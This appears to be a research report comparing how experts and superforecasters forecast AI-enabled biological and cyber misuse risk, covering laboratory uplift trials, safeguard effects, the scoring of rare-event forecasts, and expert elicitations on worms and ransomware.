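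As mentioned earlier, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists at troubleshooting. Several of the other twelve AI capabilities in the survey produced a similar increase. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results for the 22 superforecasters as similar. On this question, then, the experts show no sign of being much more pessimistic than the superforecasters, unlike the tournament's experts on extinction.

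The institute's summary gives a single median for all 46 experts, so it doesn't show whether laboratory biologists and biosecurity specialists differed. Each field had so few experts that even a large difference between the two medians could be due to chance.

The later survey by Parry and colleagues did recruit the two groups separately, but its median of 0.3% for outbreak risk combines them with the superforecasters. One piece of indirect evidence comes from the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. Their median for outbreak risk was 0.18%, so this group, mostly superforecasters, was slightly less worried than the full sample.

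In that survey, evidence also shifted all the groups' forecasts in the same direction. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. When respondents later learned that AI had made no significant difference in the real trial, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them.

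### How much safeguards would help

The 2025 study also asked what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% in that case. The institute then asked the experts to assume two kinds of safeguard:

- AI companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private (these are the numbers that make up a trained model) and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
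- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

With both safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%, which removed about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. Superforecasters also thought such measures could bring the risk most of the way back down.

A single company could not necessarily achieve the same reduction. A developer can protect its own model against jailbreaking, but it can't make its competitors keep their weights private or require DNA companies to screen orders. The 0.4% forecast is conditional on all of these measures being in place and doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

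The experts' conditional forecasts are also not entirely consistent. Their median forecast was higher if AI did well on a troubleshooting test (1.5%) than if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%), although a good test score is only indirect evidence that a model can help anyone in a laboratory. Perhaps they thought a model that did so well would help skilled people too, but the difference is also small enough to be noise.

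### A lone attacker

Righetti's report covers a narrower danger, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group rather than a state or larger organisation. His model applies the multiplication described earlier to three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else with enough money and education to be relevant. For each group he estimates its size and the shares who could do the laboratory work, would avoid being stopped, and would try in a given year. He then estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

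Righetti's result depends heavily on people with laboratory doctorates. By his central estimates, they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for roughly 70% of the present risk, because he assumes they are far more able to carry out an attack and at least ten times as likely to try. He says the share of them who might turn to terrorism is a major source of uncertainty.

He then supposes that AI passes two tests. In one, a trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. In the other, judges rate the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. He also assumes that more graduates would try because they would know that success had become more likely. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and science graduates replace laboratory biologists as the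 largest source of risk.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti recruited the experts through convenience sampling but chose people who had published different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given good answers in its 2025 study, so their agreement with that study does not independently confirm it. Each reviewer estimated the parameters, saw what the model implied, and could then give a different final answer, as several did. The table gives the medians before and after AI passes the two tests, without new safeguards.

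| Estimate | Righetti | Six experts | All eleven reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, before | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, after | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, before | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year, after | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The experts' median estimate of the present risk was 0.2%, and the median for all eleven reviewers was 0.1%. Since the combined median must lie between the medians of the two groups, the superforecasters' median must have been 0.1% or lower. The experts' median was therefore about twice as high, or somewhat more, which fits the usual pattern of experts giving higher estimates. This difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, as the experts' typical range ran from 0.01% to 1%, a factor of a hundred.

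Forecasters can also reach similar totals for different reasons. Righetti notes that the superforecasters estimated fewer people in the least trained group than he did, but gave higher rates of people turning to terrorism in all three groups (about three times as high for science graduates). These differences partly cancel out, so a final figure alone would not have shown that the superforecasters were more worried than Righetti about motive.

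The experts' medians also show why further arithmetic with group figures is risky. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled once AI passed the tests, but their median for expected deaths rose by only 40%, even though nothing in the scenario makes the epidemic less deadly. The two medians probably come from different people.

Righetti added a scenario in which AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The experts' median chance rose only a little further, to 0.8%, but their figure for expected deaths jumped to 68,000 a year, above Righetti's own 52,000. Most of the expected harm in a model like this can come from a small chance of a very large epidemic. When Righetti compared several ways of estimating the average death toll, most gave 1 million to 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the range to 0.4 million to 1.1 million.

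### Is it the question or the people?

Together, the three studies suggest that the gap between experts and superforecasters grows as the outcome becomes more extreme. The tournament's results on other dangers show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20%, about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference.

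Comparisons between studies are weak evidence, however, because the samples differed as well as the questions. Comparisons within the tournament are better, since the experts came from the same small pool throughout. They expected 1.7 times as many bioweapon attacks with more than 1,000 deaths as the superforecasters did, but their probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times as high. General pessimism would have produced similar gaps on both questions. But the experts expected fewer attacks with more than 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, and for natural pathogens the gap disappeared when the question was about killing 10% of humanity, then returned for extinction.

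A longer time horizon doesn't seem to widen the gap between experts and superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an analysis of the costs and benefits of research, uses the tournament's forecasts for several dates. It reports the experts' median probability of a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of people as 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 8.14% by 2100. Each is two to three times the superforecasters' figure.

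For engineered pathogens, the gap was probably wider in the near term. In the same analysis, the experts' annual risk nearly doubles after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points from an implied 0.2% or so. That starting level is five times the superforecasters' 0.04%, whereas the experts' total risk by 2100 is only 2.6 times as high. For AI, by contrast, Karger and colleagues found that the most worried people were especially extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones.

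Less evidence suggests that asking a more concrete question, or breaking it into parts, brings the groups' answers closer together. The tournament's concrete questions produced smaller gaps, but most of those questions were also about smaller events. Righetti broke the question into parts, but his reviewers had read his estimates first, which may have brought their answers closer together. The two groups had also already given similar answers to the 2025 study's undivided question, which left little disagreement to remove. A proper test would ask some members of each group for the overall chance of extinction and others for the chance of each step leading to it.

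The rival explanation is that the samples differ, because the tournament's organisers partly recruited experts who already worried about extinction. An older survey supports this. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave median estimates of 2% for extinction by an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one. Their figure for engineered pandemics is close to the tournament experts' 1%, although the surveys were fourteen years apart. The similarity could mean that studying such disasters leads people to the same conclusion, or that people who already hold it choose to study them.

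Recruitment could also explain why the gap is wider for more extreme outcomes. A sample drawn from people concerned about human extinction should differ from generalists most on extinction, and less on attacks that kill a thousand people. The tournament had too few ordinary virologists to show whether they share that concern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions have resolved, but the extinction forecasts run to 2100, so events won't settle the matter soon.

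The 2025 study offers a partial test, because its experts came from a different pool. They gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The tournament experts' forecasts implied an annual risk of about 0.2% over the same period for an engineered pandemic with more than 80 million deaths. If both groups were right, roughly two thirds of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people would kill 80 million. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives about one in eight, which is more plausible. People often fail to adjust their probabilities enough when the size of an event changes, so this comparison alone can't show that the two groups of experts held different views.

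But Righetti also asked participants in the 2025 study how many people a human-caused epidemic would kill once it started. They thought a toll above 100 million was far less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies. The experts thought it especially unlikely, the opposite of what the tournament would suggest.

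## Which group's forecasts have been more accurate?

No group has been the most accurate on all the shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked. Superforecasters came closest to predicting the result of a laboratory trial of AI assistance, but the experts in the 2022 tournament better predicted how quickly AI would improve. Both groups badly misjudged when AI would match leading virologists. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked yet, and the record is too short to show which group is more accurate about catastrophe.

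### When AI would match the virologists

Most participants in the 2025 study of AI and epidemic risk did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* dates this to April 2025. The institute established the result with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the test. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained another capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

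Experts and superforecasters both made this error, so it doesn't show which group forecasts more accurately. The question was also mainly about AI, and the institute had not chosen either group primarily for its knowledge of AI.

Past scores would have been a better guide. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) covers models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of the virology test more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Anyone who extended the trend in the earlier scores would probably have forecast a date well before 2030.

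Models have improved further since. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers models from nine companies, shows the leading ones scoring above its human-expert baselines and still improving. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology tests, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a sudden jump.

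### The laboratory trial

A model's high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't prove that a beginner using it could do the work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The organisers supplied equipment and materials but no instructions beyond safety training and a short course on using LLMs.

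The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, compared with four of the 77 with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives a P-value of 0.759 for this comparison, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about three times in four.

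Parry and colleagues collected the forecasts before anyone knew the result. The table shows the median forecasts converted into numbers of people, along with the success rates the trial's designers assumed when planning it.

| | Succeed with internet only (of 76) | Succeed with AI (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| 30 superforecasters | 6 (8%) | 12 (16%) |
| All 77 forecasters | 9 (12%) | 21 (27%) |
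| 17 virologists | 23 (30%) | 31 (40%) |
| Trial designers' assumption | 14 (18.8%) | 31 (40.4%) |

The superforecasters were almost exactly right about the internet group, while the virologists expected more than four times as many successes as there were. The 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. For the AI group, even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was clearly too high. If that had been the true success rate, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in only about one trial in 300.

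Dropouts don't explain the low success rates. The trial counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which forecasters might not have allowed for, but excluding them would raise the overall rate to 7% at most.

The trial's designers knew more about it than any of the forecasters. They had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but they still expected almost three times as many successes as the internet group achieved. They also underestimated how well novices would do at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on skills people learn from a mentor. The designers therefore misjudged which parts of the work beginners would find hard, rather than overrating them across the board.

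### How sure is the ranking?

Opinions varied widely within each group, which makes it harder to conclude that superforecasters are more accurate in general. Parry and colleagues ran t-tests, which estimate how often a difference this large would arise by chance if the two groups held the same views.

| Comparison | Forecast | Median forecasts | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else | With AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
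| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

None of these P-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a t-test compares averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference between typical members of the groups.

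The three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the bootstrap resamples mentioned earlier. The order is therefore fairly stable, but a different set of respondents could well have changed it.

The individual scores are stronger evidence that the virologists were less accurate than the other forecasters. Parry and colleagues scored each person on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards forecasts that are both accurate and informative. None of the 17 virologists made the top 15. If all 77 people had been equally good, the chance of that would be about 1.5%. But all 12 questions were about the same trial, and anyone who expected beginners to struggle would have done well on most of them, so the virologists may have lost points on many questions because of a single mistake.

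The virologists' forecasts also look more accurate when scored on uplift, which hazard thresholds usually concern. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial found a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both forecasts. The trial's researchers later fitted a statistical model that pooled results from the core tasks and two others. It estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, very close to the virologists' forecast, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

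The trial had too few successes to settle this. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, roughly the effect the superforecasters predicted. The trial is good evidence that beginners find the work very hard, with or without mid-2025 models, and that virologists underestimated the difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence about which group understands what AI adds.

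Parry and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion from a single noisy result. After learning the outcome, their respondents made another checkable forecast. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. That is a slow rise, given how far the virology forecasters had underestimated AI.

### Why AI helped more on screen than in the laboratory

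*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), another study of novices, found a much larger effect. Its 57 participants worked on biology problems on a computer. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

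Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues could also compare the novices with AI to experts who had used the internet but not AI. The novices beat the experts on three of those four.

The study has weaknesses. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have lowered their scores. A few novices found some of the questions posted in full online, though the researchers responded by collecting less data on one set. Everyone also knew whether they were using AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. But these problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference.

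Chance is also a poor explanation for the gap between the two studies. Active Site's pooled data suggested that AI improved success on a typical laboratory task by a factor of 1.42. The top of the range was 2.62, just below the bottom of the range in Zhang and colleagues' computer study. The models were also similar, since participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safeguards would make the gap harder to explain, because Active Site had removed the filters, while participants in the computer study used models with safeguards. However, 89.6% of the computer study's participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed.

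A better explanation is that the studies tested different abilities. In the computer tests, novices were given a well-formed question and only had to answer it correctly. In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, judge the reply and carry out the advice by hand. The trial's researchers point out that experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical language that novices may not know. Novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer.

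The trial's records fit this explanation. Models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use in one of the core tasks. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group, but their requests were correct about as often. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, so the models couldn't use pictures to work out why an experiment was failing. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

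Eight weeks was also long enough for the internet group to find much of what a model could explain on the first day. The AI group did succeed at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But most of this advantage disappeared by the end of the core sequence, because almost no one completed the hardest tasks. In a six-month trial, the AI group might have turned its head start into more successes, or the internet group might have caught up.

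In the computer study, the models alone did better on many tasks than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. Uplift could therefore grow if people become more skilled with AI, even if the models don't improve.

The two studies together show that forecasters' accuracy about AI's test scores is a poor substitute for accuracy about its effects. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated AI's performance on a virology test, but those who forecast the trial overestimated its effect in a laboratory. Someone who had correctly predicted o3's score might easily have overestimated the laboratory effect for that reason.

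### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament covered more subjects. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved, on topics including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

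Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third from the bottom in a group of 100. So the professionals and the practised forecasters knew something that the educated public didn't, but on average neither group knew more than the other.

That average hides a difference on AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

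| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. A likelihood ratio measures the experts' advantage by dividing the probability they gave to the actual outcome by the probability the superforecasters gave to it. For the Olympiad, the experts gave 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

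This result isn't decisive, because the questions aren't independent. Faster progress in AI would tend to raise all four scores, so an expert who was right about the general pace would gain on every question. The weight of the evidence is somewhere between the ratio for a single question, which is two to four, and the combined ratio of 65.

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

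In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, and the near tie in overall accuracy may partly come from such errors cancelling out. For a developer who needs forecasts about AI, the results on the AI questions are more relevant than the overall tie. But those four questions come from a period of unusually rapid progress, so we can't tell from them whether the experts would also have noticed a slowdown.

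Individual forecasters of both kinds were less accurate than two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions reward forecasters for expecting little to happen, but give almost no credit for telling a rising danger from a stable one, which matters more for judging misuse risk.

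Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain several times the difference in accuracy between groups. Even so, the median was no more accurate than the method that extended the trend.

The institute also compared people's short-run accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-term catastrophic risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these results don't support either the worriers or the sceptics.

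That result may mean that skill at predicting the next few years has little to do with judging events that have never happened. Or 38 questions may be too few to identify the skilled forecasters, which would make a real connection look weaker than it is. The small differences between groups make the second explanation plausible. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups predicted about two.

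### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, US senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and arms control, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that the median respondent put the chance of a biological terrorist attack that would kill many people at 10% within five years and 20% within ten.

The ten-year forecasts averaged 32.6%. Of the 79 people who answered, 32 put the chance at 40% or more, and four put it at 97% or more.

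Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of the nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks in the survey had occurred since 2005. They call the group's predictive ability poor and argue that almost all good predictors would have given answers below 10%.

This is fair to the four people who were nearly certain, but too harsh on the median respondent. A 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack, which is what happened. One decade without an attack is also weak evidence against the forecasts. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues combined the respondents' nuclear forecasts with the fact that no attack had occurred, and the average ten-year forecast fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

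Taking all four kinds of attack together gives a slightly stronger test. Lugar suggested that the combined risk over ten years was as high as 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack, the actual outcome. A sceptic who put the risk at 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance. The likelihood ratio favours the sceptic by about three to one, which is some evidence but not enough to persuade anyone with good reasons to worry.

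A longer record separates the extreme forecasts from the moderate ones. Booker and colleagues calculate the chance of several quiet five-year periods in a row under different forecasts. The chance of three in a row is 62% if the forecast risk is 15% per period, 43% if it is 25%, and only 9% if it is 55%. The respondents forecast only the first period, so the calculation assumes that they would have given the same answer for the later ones.

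The survey can't show that threat specialists in general exaggerate. Lugar invited people whose opinions he valued, and warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. More than three quarters of the respondents thought their own country was spending too little on nonproliferation. Some may also have answered 50% to mean they had no idea. About 14% of the ten-year answers on biological attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 9% in the band below and 4% in the band above. No superforecasters or members of the public answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

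Lugar's warning had little effect on how others used the numbers. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey and counted only 14 that criticised its methods or results.

A US government commission made a bolder prediction a few years later. Its December 2008 report, described in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, said that terrorists were likely to attack somewhere in the world with biological or nuclear weapons within five years. If the commission meant attacks on the scale that Lugar had asked about, none happened. Its forecast was then more clearly wrong than that of the median respondent in Lugar's survey, provided "likely" means more than 50%. It was also less precise, because readers have to guess the probability before scoring it.

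### How long would it take to score a catastrophe forecast?

Forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic involve much smaller probabilities than Lugar's respondents gave, so a year without such an epidemic is even weaker evidence of their accuracy. For example, one such year would barely help show whether a forecast of 0.3% a year was more accurate than one of 1.5%. Those figures match the median expert's baseline and conditional forecasts in the 2025 survey.

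If a year passes without such an epidemic, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second had given it 98.5%. The likelihood ratio is

0.997 / 0.985 ≈ 1.012

One quiet year therefore favours the lower forecast by about 1.2%. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the ratio after n quiet years is 1.012 multiplied by itself n times. To favour the lower forecast by ten to one requires

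(0.997 / 0.985)^n = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 2.303 / 0.0121 ≈ 190 years

If the evidence favored the lower of the two forecasts by ten to one, someone who began with no preference between them would give it a 91% chance of being right. Ten years without an event would favor the lower forecast by only 1.13 to one, and fifty years would favor it by 1.8 to one.

Even if the lower forecast of 0.3% a year is correct, the chance of going 190 years without an epidemic is about 57%. An epidemic would favour the higher forecast of 1.5% a year by five to one, cancelling out the evidence from about 133 years without one. That would be a large shift, but the lower forecast could still be correct and the epidemic a matter of bad luck.

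For small risks, the number of quiet years needed to distinguish two forecasts at ten to one is about 2.3 divided by the difference between their yearly probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities hardly matters, so even a large proportional disagreement can take a long time to settle. Parry and colleagues' survey found a two-hundredfold spread, from 0.005% to 1%, and distinguishing those two forecasts would take about 230 quiet years.

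The problem is worse for forecasts of extinction. Superforecasters in the tournament put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%, while experts put it at 1%. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9999 / 0.99, or about 1.01, so almost eight decades of evidence would barely reduce a hundredfold disagreement.

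The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk doesn't change, which is unrealistic for AI misuse. Years without attacks before a powerful model exists are weak evidence about the risk after its release. New safeguards would change the risk too, and an absence of attacks could then mean either that the danger was always small or that the safeguards worked.

Forecasts of smaller, more common events could be tested sooner. If two forecasters put the yearly risk of a minor outbreak at 3% and 15%, about 17 years without one would favor the lower forecast by ten to one. Asking many questions at once would also help. With fifty independent questions, each with yearly forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5%, reaching the same ratio would take about four years if none of the events occurred. But the risks from AI are unlikely to be independent, because a single new model could raise many of them at once.

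## Does the pattern hold for cyberattacks and political persuasion?

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so forecasts about them should be easier to check than forecasts of epidemics. But researchers have only begun to ask insiders and outsiders the same questions about them. In one small survey, security experts and superforecasters roughly agreed about the size of the danger. Within two other panels, security experts disagreed widely, partly about what an AI system's test scores mean for real attacks. On political persuasion, good experiments now show what AI can do, but they don't compare experts' forecasts with the public's.

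### Computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. They focused on worms that destroy or lock data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents.

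Respondents compared two futures. In one, AI stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to produce the hardest component of such a worm. In that future, anyone could also download the models, which had no safeguards. Under those conditions, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

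The median expert and the median superforecaster agreed on the order of magnitude of the overall estimate. They disagreed more about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are, and people within each group disagreed about these too. Respondents had read a draft of Halstead and Righetti's analysis before answering, which may have made their overall estimates more similar. The same may have happened in Righetti's study of lone attackers.

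There is better evidence about motive for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of machines. Security then improved, and states carried out the recent major attacks. Halstead and Righetti infer that many people would try again if AI made such attacks easy enough.

The median superforecaster expected AI to provide this much help in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. The generalists therefore expected faster progress, the reverse of the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Both forecasts came before Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with much stronger hacking skills, and Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late. They did not consider the condition met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards. But they found it hard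 to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos would meet it.

The median respondent in each group also favoured some restriction over releasing such a model freely. The options included keeping it private behind safeguards and giving trusted defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed about how much either would help, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

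### What is a test score worth to a criminal?

Security experts can disagree just as sharply when they all have the same evidence about an AI model. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Nine attended, and two of them left after the first hour. The team also discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

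The workshop covered a criminal group's development of malicious software, one step in an attack on a large company. The experts started from an assumed 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. They then re-estimated that chance for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task the AI could solve from Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises.

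The experts worked in two groups and answered privately before and after a short discussion. The table gives the average of each group's final answers for the first four tasks, calculated from individual responses. The fastest human team's time serves as a measure of difficulty.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
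| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Combining the groups, Murray and colleagues estimate a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that had mastered Cybench.

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy, since a real attack involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. One member of Group B could not have done the fourth task in four hours, but still put the chance of success at only 33%, reasoning that "building LLM tools is still hard".

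The organisers had spread people from the same organisation across the two groups, so a difference between employers is an unlikely explanation. Discussion may have widened the gap. On the fourth task, Group A's average rose from about 52% to 58% after discussion, mostly because one member moved from 40% to 55%, while Group B's went from about 34% to 33%. By then Group A had three people and Group B had two, so these averages are weak evidence about the profession. The participants also saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt that this nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

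Group B's objection resembles the lesson of the laboratory trial of AI assistance, but the trial supports it only weakly. Hackers work at a computer, and AI helped novices in biology far more there than in the laboratory.

### The ransomware panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer study that applied the same approach to a complete attack. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a modified Delphi study, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario was a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert made 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering ten factors, such as the number of attackers and the size of the ransom, at five levels of AI ability. Superforecasters led the discussion between rounds but gave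 no estimates, so the study can't show whether they would have disagreed with the experts.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. The scale may partly explain this, since a probability can't go above 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit.

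Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' views as evidence. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across individual experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some adjusted for disagreement and others hardly did. Some answers also appear to be mistakes. One expert's figure for criminals with AI was a third of the stated figure for criminals without it, and another expert gave identical answers at every level of AI ability.

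A commenter on the blog post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* thought that asking experts directly about damage would be more informative than multiplying so many factors. A model that treats the factors separately can miss how they affect each other. For example, very profitable attacks would attract many more attackers, and heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches for worms. Their model estimated that expected damage would increase by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while direct estimates of total damage were in the tens of billions. The figures measure different things, because the model counts only the first major attack of the year.

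### Simulated experts

The human panel covered only one of the nine attack scenarios in the ransomware study. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the character of five different security experts. A human expert then looked through the results for implausible numbers.

The team tested this method on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare it with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, and in some cases the humans' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

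The simulated experts also varied less than the humans and were less consistent about when they gave wide ranges. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the less capable one could.

Narrow ranges can distort the result even when the best guesses look sensible. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk. Part of the reason was their view that AI tools would get in the way of highly skilled attackers, but part was arithmetic. For quantities, the model calculates the mean as

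mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

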